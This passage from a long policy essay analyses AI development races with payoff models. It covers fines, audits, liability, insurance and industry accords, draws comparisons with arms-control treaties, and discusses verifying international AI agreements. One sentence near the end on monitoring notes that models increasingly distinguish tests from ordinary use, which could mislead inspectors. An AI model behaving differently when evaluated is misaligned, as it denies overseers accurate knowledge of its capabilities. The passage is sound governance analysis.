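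The legal scale from intent down to true accident is better for judging blame than any of these labels. If the developer of the medical assistant knew that turning off the check might kill someone, it was reckless. If it never looked into the danger but should have, it was negligent. The scale also avoids a difficulty that Clarke later saw. Commenting on the post, he thought a harm could be called structural if it was mostly due to incentives, but that it was unclear what "mostly" means and that the labels were more confusing than helpful.

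Rob Bensinger, another commenter on Krueger's post, saw a practical problem with legal terms. A machine learning researcher who does not feel reckless at work may conclude that a warning about "recklessness risk" is meant for someone else. Bensinger also thought such terms draw attention to the developer's psychology and away from the properties of the AI.

A more basic limit is that the ladder applies to one actor at a time. If ten developers turn off their safety checks, a court can find all ten reckless, but that does not explain why ten otherwise ordinary companies did it or show whether an eleventh will follow. In a starker example from Byrnes, two countries at war each use AGI to try to win, and the systems wipe out humanity in the crossfire. The systems did what the generals wanted, and Byrnes did not think that either side need have misused its AI. A judge might find both sets of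 generals reckless, but preventing such a war would also require knowing why each side felt it needed the weapons.

### What a third label changes

*Reframing AGI Threat Models* (Ngo, 2024) suggests a demanding standard for labels of this kind. It proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment because the distinction makes too little difference to what people should do. For example, monitoring users for bad intentions requires much of the same equipment as monitoring AI systems for bad behaviour. A single label can also hide important differences. "Misuse" covers biological weapons built by terrorists and by states, but openly available AI might make terrorists more dangerous while helping others defend themselves against states, which would have the technology anyway.

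Structural risk, the third category in the older literature, is the fourth in DeepMind's scheme, where its main practical effect is to mark where the company's technical work ends. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of the paper's scope because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions, which a developer cannot easily create. The paper adds that better alignment techniques would still help, since regulators could then require models to meet loosely worded standards that are hard to write into code today.

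The label "structural risks" also makes it easy for a developer to leave the problem of competition to others while competing itself. Shah and colleagues do this only in part. They call for wider agreement on safety standards to prevent a race to the bottom, and in their section on mistakes they warn that competitive pressure could lead armed forces to use AI despite the risks. Both remarks apply the structural perspective outside the category of structural risks.

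The perspective does better than the category by Ngo's standard. If investigators call the patient's death a mistake, they will probably recommend more testing. If they also notice the faster rival, they may recommend a rule requiring every developer to keep its safety check. Moving the death from a list of mistakes to a list of structural risks adds nothing to that advice. Ngo would instead focus on "misaligned coalitions", groups of people and AI systems that try to seize power illegitimately. That focus would leave out the rival, because two law-abiding companies in a race are not trying to seize power.

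The best argument for treating structure as a category of risk is that a category can get its own budget and staff, while a cause that contributes to every risk may end up as nobody's job. Kilian wants to build an index of structural risk and run simulations with many interacting actors, and a funder can more easily pay for these than for a way of analysing risk. Bengio and colleagues instead placed competitive pressure among the difficulties of managing AI risks in general. A government or company could similarly give one team the job of examining the incentives behind every risk it tracks.

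## Changing incentives within a country

Zwetsloot and Dafoe end their essay by recommending that social scientists and historians be brought in, and that everyone who works on AI policy think more about creating or adapting collective norms and institutions. They do not propose a particular fine, audit or treaty. Their argument implies that governments should change the incentives, but these recommendations only prepare for that, since putting a historian on an advisory panel does not change what a company gains by skipping a test.

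According to the essay, countries usually change incentives through legislatures, agencies and courts, which write regulations and specify who is liable for a harm. Everyone affected knows about these rules and accepts them, "even if begrudgingly". Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the biggest obstacle in practice is that regulators lack resources and competence. Norms and institutions also require a roughly common definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw the lines, the technical means to monitor those lines, and the political means to punish anyone who crosses them.

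### Four things a government can change

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, worked out when a company in a race does better by being careful. All three were at OpenAI at the time. Let *p* be the chance, in the company's estimation, that its rival will be careful. The company gets *a* if both are careful, *b* if only it is, *c* if only its rival is, and *d* if neither is. It should be careful when

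*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

In the dilemma described earlier, *a* is 3, *b* is 0, *c* is 4 and *d* is 1, so the inequality is false for every value of *p*. A government can try to make it true in four ways.

| Lever | Effect on the inequality | Instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for cutting corners | Lowers *c* and *d* | Fines, liability, insurance premiums |
| Size of the prize | Lowers *c* | Taxes on very large profits, agreements to share gains |
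| Cost of safety | Raises *a* and *b* | Subsidies, shared safety research |
| What rivals know of each other | Raises *p* if rivals are in fact careful | Audits, public reports |

In the earlier example of a market that pays the winner 95 and the runner-up 5, a precaution that made a firm five percentage points less likely to win cost it 4.5 on average. If the winner had to give 30 to the runner-up, the gap between their payoffs would shrink from 90 to 30, and the same precaution would cost 1.5. Askell and colleagues mention such agreements, which companies would have to sign before they knew who would win. A smaller prize would also weaken the incentive to develop useful products.

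Subsidies have a different drawback, which is that they require public money. In the dilemma, the government could make care the better choice by paying each careful developer a little more than 1, but with two developers this would cost it more than 2. A fine that deters everyone brings in no money, but the government pays only for monitoring. Tsoy similarly concluded that in AI supply chains, subsidies raise both safety spending and profits but need public funds, while fines and audits raise safety spending but reduce profits.

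### How large a penalty has to be

The expected penalty, *F*, is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A developer that goes fast gets 4 − *F* against a careful rival and 1 − *F* against a fast one, while a careful developer still gets 3 or 0. If *F* is above 1, being careful is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does. If the regulator catches one violation in four, the fine must exceed 4, which is the full payoff from going fast against a careful rival.

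The penalty benefits the developers themselves, because both are careful and get 3 each instead of both going fast and getting 1 each. A company may therefore have good commercial reasons to ask for a rule that restricts it. Askell and colleagues give the example of Microsoft, which called for regulation of facial recognition. Safeguards against misuse may not pay for themselves when the law neither requires them nor makes companies liable.

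A smaller penalty can be enough when the problem is mostly distrust. In the assurance game, a developer needs to be 50% confident that its rival will be careful before it will be careful too. An expected penalty of 0.5 for going fast lowers that threshold to 25%. Two developers who each see a 40% chance that the other will be careful would then switch from going fast to being careful.

The calculation fails if a company cannot pay the fine. Suppose a developer's assets are worth only 2. A fine of 4 then costs it no more than a fine of 2, and if the regulator catches one violation in four, the expected penalty is only 0.5. To deter this developer, the regulator would have to catch more than half of all violations.

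Regulation can also fail because the regulator lacks expertise. Suppose inspectors fine 25% of developers that go fast, but mistakenly fine 15% of careful ones. Being careful now lowers the chance of a fine by only 10 percentage points, so the fine has to exceed 10 instead of 4. If the inspectors cannot tell careful developers from reckless ones at all, no fine is large enough. Askell and colleagues warn that measuring the safety of an AI system may be extremely hard even for people who understand its technical details, so more staff might not solve the problem.

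### Fines and disclosure laws

Drug companies also race to be first, but they don't generally compete by neglecting safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces already make companies in older industries bear more of the cost of their failures. This is some evidence that penalties can work even where speed is valuable. But drug regulators can rely on clinical trials, and AI has no equally well-established test.

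Bengio and colleagues report that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some voluntary safety practices into legal requirements. The European Union has the largest fines. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is too early to know how often the Commission will use these powers or how large its fines will be.

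New York's RAISE Act at first allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*, an amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million, closer to the penalties in California's law. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

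The amendment also reserved the heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Even the smallest of these companies takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine for a first violation is less than one day's revenue. The European maximum is at least 11 days' revenue for a company of any size. Even that may not be enough, because if the Commission catches one violation in four, the expected penalty for most large developers is less than three days' revenue, and an early release could easily be worth more.

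The RAISE Act also penalises poor disclosure rather than speed. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, and New York's attorney general can sue large developers that fail to report or make false statements, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* explains. A company that describes weak precautions accurately may therefore avoid a penalty. The law does more to inform rivals, customers and officials about a developer than to penalise it for taking risks.

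New York has at least begun to deal with the obstacle that Zwetsloot and Dafoe named. Large developers must pay assessments that fund the state's oversight, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the Department of Financial Services has broad power to write further rules, so it could make the requirements more specific as its staff learn more.

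### Audits

An audit makes it more likely that someone will discover a violation. Earlier drafts of the RAISE Act required third-party audits, but the final version does not. Illinois became the first state to require them when its governor signed Senate Bill 315 in July 2026. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits don't start until January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

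Under the Illinois law, developers with revenue above $500 million will have to hire an independent third party each year to check that they comply. According to the General Assembly's text of the law, the framework they must follow covers, among other things, how they secure unreleased models against theft and how they review risks before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The rule on internal use matters in a race because a company's lead may come from a model it has not yet sold.

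Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If audits raised the chance of catching a violation from 25% to 80%, the maximum expected penalty for a first violation would rise from $250,000 to $800,000. That is still very little for a company of this size. The audits may have more effect by showing investors, customers and competitors which companies follow their own procedures.

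This information could help rivals in an assurance game trust one another. But it would have to be about precautions, not capabilities, because in some models of racing, companies take more risks once they learn how capable their competitors are. For example, an audit report could state whether a developer ran its required tests without publishing the scores.

The company also chooses and pays its auditor, who may lose a client by reporting too many failures. Evidence on whether this happens in Illinois will not be available until well into 2028. Auditors, like inspectors, find it hard to judge whether an AI system is safe, so they may concentrate on paperwork, which is easier to check.

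### Liability

The Illinois penalties are tiny compared with the harms the law is meant to prevent. An earlier version of the bill defined a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A $3 million fine is 0.3% of $1 billion. Liability can come closer to matching the full harm, because a court can order a company to compensate the people it harmed. Liability also means the government doesn't have to decide in advance which precautions each company should take.

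Trout's review of the economic research on liability, in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), suggests that liability matters less when an accident hurts customers, who can take their business elsewhere, than when it hurts strangers. Some studies found that stricter liability had little or no effect on product safety. This pattern fits Dafoe's view that the precautions most at risk in a race are those customers have no reason to pay for.

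It may be difficult to hold any one company liable for a diffuse harm, such as the loss of trust in online sources that Askell and colleagues mention. Courts also act after the damage is done, so the threat of a lawsuit has to deter the company beforehand, but a company has little reason to worry about damages far beyond what it can pay. New York's RAISE Act creates no private right of action, and only the attorney general can enforce Illinois's new law, so victims in both states still have to rely on ordinary tort law.

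### Insurance

Suppose a developer has assets of $2 billion and a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that does $10 billion of damage. A precaution that costs $30 million a year would halve the risk. It would prevent an average of $50 million of damage a year but save the company only $10 million, because the company cannot lose more than $2 billion. A company interested only in profit would not take the precaution. The usual remedy for companies that could not pay for the harm they cause is compulsory insurance.

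Now suppose the law requires the developer to insure itself for the full $10 billion, and the insurer charges an annual premium equal to the average loss. The precaution lowers the premium from $100 million to $50 million, so it is well worth its $30 million cost. But this works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer has taken the precaution. If it cannot, the premium stays the same, and the developer has even less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, a problem economists call moral hazard.

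Trout argues that the balance between these effects depends on the kind of risk and on how the insurance market works. Studies of environmental damage found that companies unable to pay for accidents took too little care, and that compulsory insurance could help. Car insurers jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash. But insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers, and some have encouraged clients to limit their liability through superficial compliance or by hiding information.

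Trout recommends requiring developers of the most capable AI to carry insurance that covers only catastrophic accidents. A single specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers, would cover the few major companies. It would have no competitor to undercut, and it could pay for safety research that benefits all its members. The law would stop a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer it owns alone. Trout has an interest in the subject because he works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though he says it did not fund the research.

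Insurers can cover only part of the danger. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions, so they could pay a claim of that size themselves, and he expects insurance to help more with smaller firms' inability to pay. The group of smaller firms may be shrinking. Trout included Anthropic in it, with revenue of about $2 billion a year, but Reuters's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) put the annual rate far higher by the end of July 2026.

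Trout also sees reasons for even rich developers to carry insurance, including overconfident founders and safety research that no single company wants to pay for. No insurer can compensate anyone for human extinction. Trout hopes that preventing smaller catastrophes would also reduce the risk of extinction, though that depends on whether the two have similar causes.

### Agreements between companies

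If every developer would be better off with more caution, they might try to agree on it without waiting for a government. Askell and colleagues stress that such companies could still compete to build the better product while agreeing on a minimum level of safety or pooling research on shared problems, such as how to test for dangerous behaviour.

Evidence from two American industries suggests that companies can do much of the work of such agreements themselves, but still need an outsider who can punish members for cheating. After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. Chemical companies have a programme called Responsible Care. Askell and colleagues report that observers generally consider the nuclear institute more successful. This may be because it has an agreement with the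 government's nuclear regulator, which can monitor the scheme and impose meaningful sanctions.

Antitrust law limits what competing companies can agree on, to stop them from colluding at their customers' expense, for example by fixing prices. A price war is a collective-action problem for the companies in it, and the public benefits when they fail to solve it. A court therefore cannot approve an agreement just because it helps competitors escape a situation they all dislike.

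Good intentions about safety may not make an agreement between competitors legal either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), American engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous work, but the Supreme Court rejected this defence. Developers probably run little legal risk by sharing methods for testing models, whereas an agreement to delay their products until all of them are ready would deprive customers of those products in the meantime. A law requiring the same delay would avoid the problem because the companies would not be deciding together.

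### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord sets no legal penalty for a company that breaks its promise, so the payoffs in the dilemma stay at 3, 4, 0 and 1, and each developer still does better by going fast.

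The accord might affect incentives through reputation. If a developer that breaks a public promise loses 0.5 in trust, the dilemma is unchanged, because the loss is below 1. In an assurance game, the loss has the same effect as an expected fine of 0.5, and a developer needs to be only a little more than 25% confident in its rival. The auditors could also raise that confidence if the companies let others see the audit findings.

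Companies sometimes regulate themselves to keep governments from doing it. If the accord makes Congress less likely to pass a law with real penalties, it could leave incentives weaker than they would have been without it. It could also strengthen them, since lawmakers can more easily require an audit that companies already know how to do.

### How rules can backfire

A badly targeted rule can make AI less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The developer chooses how much safety to build in, and the specialist can then add more. They share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product.

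A simple example shows how their result comes about. Suppose revenue is twice the level of safety, the two companies split it equally, and each pays the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.5, so the product reaches 1.0 and each company earns 0.75. Suppose the government then requires the specialist, but not the developer, to ensure that the product reaches at least 0.9. The developer can add nothing, and the specialist will still comply because it makes a small profit even when it supplies the full 0.9 itself. The rule lowers safety from 1.0 to 0.9 because the developer can rely on the specialist to meet it.

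| Rule | Safety of the product | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Specialist must reach 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Developer must reach 0.6 and specialist 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Regulating both companies makes the product safer and both of them richer. Each is willing to add more safety if the other does too, and the law assures each that the other will. Laufer and colleagues found this effect as well as the harmful one. Tsoy, who modelled competition between specialists and bargaining over fees in more detail, found no case in which a minimum standard lowered spending on safety, though a very strict standard could drive the developer out of the market. His model assumes perfect enforcement, which is another reason it is not much help in judging the laws on catastrophic risk in Illinois and New York.

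Rules can also protect large companies from smaller competitors. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue spends 1% of it on compliance, while one with $20 billion spends only 0.025%. The $500 million threshold in the state laws exempts small companies from the heaviest duties, but it may also exempt a new company with a powerful model and few customers. New York's original definition of a large developer was based on computing power and could have covered such a company.

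A government that acts early may choose the wrong rule and find it hard to replace, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may act only after the harm has occurred. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". It gives governments a reason to start with reporting and audits, which produce evidence, and to raise penalties once regulators can tell careful developers from reckless ones.

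Finally, Askell and colleagues think AI companies can relocate fairly easily, which could lead governments to compete for them by relaxing their rules. This risk is smaller than it looks within the United States. New York's law applies to models that developers build or operate in the state, so a company would have to give up its users there to escape it. The laws in California, New York and Illinois also follow the same basic template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so companies have less to gain by moving between those states.

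A foreign rival that never enters the market is a harder problem. Suppose a government imposes an expected penalty above 1 on its own developer, while a foreign developer faces none and goes fast. The home developer will be careful and get 0 instead of 1, while the foreign developer will get 4 instead of 1. A government that expects this has a reason not to impose the penalty, even if it would willingly do so as long as the foreign developer faced the same one.

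## Changing incentives between states

A government may hesitate to restrict its own AI developers because a foreign rival would carry on, and no court or regulator has the authority to restrict developers in both countries. International relations scholars call this anarchy. As Dafoe explains in his handbook chapter, nobody above the great powers can make and enforce laws, so each relies on force as a last resort. Governments may therefore agree on a goal and still fail to build the institutions to reach it. They all consider nuclear war a disaster, for instance, but have not managed to cut the world's arsenal to a few hundred warheads.

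An international agreement has to enforce itself, which means each state must do better by keeping it than by breaking it. Suppose two states in the dilemma with payoffs of 3, 4, 0 and 1 promise to be careful for ten years. If both keep the promise, each gets 3 a year, or 30 in all. A state that secretly goes fast gets 4 a year until its rival finds out and goes fast too, and 1 a year after that. If the rival finds out after two years, the cheating state gets 16 in all. It does better by cheating only if it can hide the violation for about seven years. As in the repeated game between developers, the threat of retaliation doesn't deter cheating if cheating wins the race outright.

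### Four conditions

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's first condition for new norms and institutions is that states define the problem in roughly the same way. States can do this even if their motives differ. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims (disarmament, stability and advantage over a rival) and shows that President Richard Nixon's administration pursued more than one of them in a single treaty on missile defence. With AI, one government may worry most about terrorists, another about losing control of its own systems, and another about its rival's lead. This last worry is hard to turn into a shared problem because the rival is unlikely to see its own lead as a danger.

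States must also agree on which AI systems a rule covers. A ban on "dangerous AI" would be useless because each side would call its own systems safe. A rule that developers must test any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power is clearer, but it goes out of date as developers learn to build equally capable models with less.

Enforcing an agreement between states requires the technical means to detect a violation, and other states need the political means to punish it. The threat of punishment is credible only if punishing would still make sense after the violation. A state that values the agreement may overlook a small violation to save the rest, and a state considering cheating may count on this.

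Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not think that meeting all four conditions would guarantee success. They took hope from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which they briefly mention as cases where nations held off a technology's destabilising effects "at least for a while".

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in May 1972 to limit weapons that shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. These weapons are defensive, but a country that can stop most of its rival's missiles has less to fear from retaliation, and so has less reason to refrain from striking first.

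Suppose 300 of a state's warheads would survive a first strike. If its rival had a nationwide defence that stopped 90% of them, 30 would get through. To land 200, the state would need 2,000 surviving warheads, which gives it a reason to build many more missiles. If the rival had only 100 interceptors, they could stop at most 100 of the 300, so at least 200 would land. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*, the two governments reasoned in this way, expecting limits on defences to reduce the need for new offensive weapons and to keep each side vulnerable enough that neither would attack first. In terms of the earlier model, the treaty kept the pre-emption threshold high.

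The treaty at first allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, the parties could not build defences at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. They could put new early-warning radars only on the edges of their territory, facing outwards, because a radar in the interior might help guide a nationwide defence. They also agreed to discuss limits on any future system based on different physical principles.

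Breaches of most of these limits were easy to see from above, and the parties checked compliance with their own satellites and other intelligence equipment. Each promised not to interfere with the other's surveillance or deliberately hide things from it. Neither could see inside the other's laboratories, so they took the ban on developing and testing mobile defences to apply only once field tests began.

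The Soviet Union broke the treaty by building a 30-storey radar near Krasnoyarsk, in the interior of Siberia. Cloud and the long Arctic night delayed its detection, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. The United States then complained for more than five years, partly through the treaty's joint commission for such disputes. The commission could not impose sanctions, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Instead, American negotiators said in an August 1988 statement, published by the Federation of American Scientists (1988), that they could not conclude any new strategic arms agreements while the radar stood.

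In the autumn of 1989, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to his parliament that the radar was an "open violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. The Soviet Union began dismantling it the following spring to clear the way for a new treaty, the same newspaper reported in *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990). The punishment worked because the Soviet government wanted something the United States could withhold. It took years to work, but the delay did little harm because one radar cannot defend a country. A hidden AI project might do far more harm in that time.

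The United States left the treaty lawfully, since either party could withdraw with six months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. In *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2001), President George W. Bush said that the treaty hindered defences against missile attacks by terrorists or "rogue" states. During his campaign he had promised to offer Russia amendments first, but his administration never proposed any. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. The Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II* (2002) records that Russia abandoned an agreement on offensive missiles at almost the same time.

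Bush defined the problem differently from his predecessors in 1972, because he was worried about countries and groups that the treaty did not bind. An agreement on AI between the United States and China could come under the same strain if a third country caught up, or if open-weight models gave many others similar capabilities.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. The best known of these chemicals are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs fit the structural argument because they worked as intended, and one household giving up its spray cans would have made no noticeable difference to the ozone layer.

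Substitutes for CFCs made the agreement cheaper to carry out. Once chemical companies could develop replacements, they stood to gain from a ban that would force customers to buy the new products. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them. Some replacements turned out to warm the climate, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase those down as well.

The parties also restricted trade in CFCs, and in some products containing them, with countries that had not joined. Suppose giving up CFCs costs a country 3, and staying outside the treaty costs it 10 times the members' share of the world market. At a 20% share, staying out costs 2, so the country does better outside, but once the share passes 30% it does better by joining. Trade restrictions can therefore turn a dilemma into something more like an assurance game, in which each new member gives the remaining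 countries more reason to join.

Poorer countries received an extra ten years to comply, and in 1990 richer countries agreed to a fund that would pay the added cost of switching. If the fund covers 2 of the 3 that switching costs in the example, a country should join once the treaty includes more than 10% of the market. Every member of the United Nations has now ratified the protocol.

Violations also leave evidence in the air. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. Researchers later used measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

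AI resembles missile defence in that two powers lead the field and each fears what the other might do with an advantage. It also resembles CFCs, because private companies make the product and a few suppliers control an essential input, which for AI is advanced chips.

| Condition | ABM Treaty | Montreal Protocol | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared definition | Defences can encourage a first strike | CFCs destroy ozone | Governments fear different things, including each other's lead |
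| Agreed lines | Numbers and locations of interceptors and radars | Amounts of listed chemicals | Possibly computing power or required tests |
| Monitoring | Satellites | Reported figures and air measurements | Large data centres are visible, but software is not |
| Punishment | Refusal of further agreements | Loss of trade | Possibly loss of access to chips |

The United States already restricts chip sales to China, but China cannot escape these restrictions by signing a treaty, as countries could escape the Montreal Protocol's trade rules by joining it. This gives China more reason to build its own chip industry, which Kilian says it has done.

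The largest difference from CFCs is that AI has no obvious substitute. A refrigerator keeps food just as cold with a different gas, but a country that gives up its most capable AI systems may lose economic and military power. Narrower limits might be easier to accept. For example, a developer could remove detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses from a general chatbot, and the chatbot would still be useful to nearly everyone.

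### Transparency and security

An arms race costs both sides money and often leaves neither stronger, yet governments seldom agree to avoid one. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is mainly because inspections can reveal too much. A state could remove its rival's fear that it will cheat by letting inspectors go anywhere, but a visit that proves a base contains no banned missiles may also show how to attack the base.

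Suppose a state gains 20 by secretly building a weapon if nobody notices, and loses 30 if its rival finds out. The state can expect to gain from cheating unless the chance of detection is at least 40%. If satellites alone provide a 50% chance, the two sides can reach an agreement without inspectors. If satellites provide only 20%, the state has to admit inspectors, and the rival may learn enough to be tempted to attack. If that temptation would arise only once inspections could catch 60% of violations, any detection rate between 40% and 60% would support an agreement. But if it would arise at 30%, no level of inspection would satisfy both sides, although both would prefer an agreement to an arms race.

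In Coe and Vaynman's model, states that don't face this trade-off can always make a deal, however tempting it is to cheat, because they can agree to monitoring so thorough that they don't need to trust each other. Because of the trade-off, Coe and Vaynman also expect limits to be easier to agree on than bans in some cases. If a state may keep 100 nuclear weapons, one hidden extra changes little, so its rivals can accept looser inspections than they could under a ban.

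Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build in yards where spies could count them. They failed to limit armies and air forces because doing so would have required inspections, and Britain did not want France to find out that its military stocks had fallen dangerously low. Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors even after Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes, because the office that had hidden the weapons also protected him personally, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. The United States took his obstruction as evidence that he was still hiding weapons.

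The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows that good design can ease the problem. The missiles it banned were mobile and could evade satellites, so the United States at first demanded inspections at any time and place. American officials later realised that they could not accept such inspections at their own sites. Part of the solution was a sensor, installed at a missile factory, that could recognise the banned type without revealing technical details of the other missiles made there.

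Coe and Vaynman expected warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar impact, because a warship is large and doesn't look like anything civilian. An AI data centre is also hard to hide, because of its size and power supply. But inspecting the inside is risky, as it is with the missile factory. An inspector who can examine a model closely may be able to steal it, and the same building may hold military software and private companies' data.

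### Why nuclear weapons may be easier to control

Nuclear technology is the usual comparison for AI. In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), a study of early attempts to control the atomic bomb, the historian Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe list seven ways in which the analogy is poor. Dafoe later condensed the list into six reasons to expect military AI to be harder to control.

| Reason | Nuclear weapons | Military AI |
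|---|---|---|
| Dual use | Easier to separate from peaceful technology | Hard to separate from beneficial applications |
| Value | Smaller economic and scientific benefits | Very large benefits outside the military |
| Diffusion | Assets held in fewer places | Assets and innovation spread around the world |
| Understanding the risk | The danger is plain | Risks may be subtle or depend on theory |
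| Verification and control | Tests and missiles are visible, and fuel and centrifuges are bottlenecks | Cyber weapons are hidden, and the chips have many civilian uses |
| Strategic value of progress | Levels off once retaliation is secure | May keep rising |

The first two reasons reinforce each other. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) describes the dilemma for states that want to curb military competition without losing valuable civilian uses. The more valuable those uses are, the more states lose from an overly broad limit.

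The last reason may matter most for a race. Dafoe argued that a 300th warhead adds little to a country's security, and wrote in 2022 that this was why China had kept fewer than 300 for nearly six decades. Outside estimates have since put China's arsenal at about 600, so a state may keep building a weapon even after its value levels off. With AI, a government may expect each improvement to bring a further advantage, which would give it a reason to keep racing however large its lead.

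Other differences favour cooperation on AI. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the great powers of the 1940s had incompatible economic systems and knew less about one another than today's do. But those governments had just seen what atomic bombs did to two cities, whereas today's governments may need to act on AI before they have an equally vivid warning.

### What monitors can detect

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent approaches to checking large AI projects while keeping their contents confidential. Some use chips' built-in security features or monitoring devices attached to the chips, and others rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. Engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test some of the technology.

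Several imperfect methods can work well together. If six methods each have an independent 30% chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88%. But the methods may not fail independently. A government that hides a whole data centre defeats both the features in its chips and any devices inspectors would have attached, leaving only its own employees to report it.

These methods suit rules about projects that use thousands of chips, but they are much weaker against someone who modifies an existing model on a few machines or runs a stolen copy. A record of the calculations may show that a country trained a large model, but not whether the model designs medicines or weapons. Inspectors with full access might still misjudge what a model can do, since models are increasingly able to distinguish tests from ordinary use.

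States could therefore verify limits on large training runs with some confidence, but a ban on particular military uses would depend much more on trust. The ABM Treaty's negotiators faced a similar choice, and they restricted field tests but not laboratory work.

### Diplomacy on launches, incidents and pace

Governments have gone furthest in limiting AI's role in nuclear launches. Besides the agreement between Biden and Xi, Horowitz lists France and the United Kingdom among the states that have said they will not integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons. Outsiders cannot easily check these promises, because they concern software and procedures in command centres. The promises are least reliable from states that fear a disarming strike, because those states have the most reason to automate.

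Sixty countries have also endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which sets out shared norms. Horowitz suggests adding an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Cold War arrangement for incidents at sea. Its members would share information about the systems they deploy to make accidents less likely to escalate.

The United States and China took a step in this direction after a summit between Trump and Xi. On 25 September 2026, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. In its statement a day later, China used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). This small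 difference in names suggests that the two governments may not yet define the subject the same way.

An incident channel can help two countries even if they agree to no limits on AI. If an AI agent from one country broke into a power company's network in the other, officials could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered the attack, though the other side would still have to decide whether to believe them. The channel reduces the risk of misunderstanding, but it does not change what either country gains from building more powerful systems.

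Proposals to slow development would have to change that. The letter "Pacing the Frontier" discussed the subject in July 2026, and in September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

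This order makes sense in a race. A company can admit evaluators without giving up much, even if its rivals refuse to, but it could lose its lead if it slowed down alone. Evaluators could also supply some of the information that a later agreement would need. But foreign governments would have to trust the evaluators, and they might not trust people invited by an American company.

### Whether restraint helps rivals

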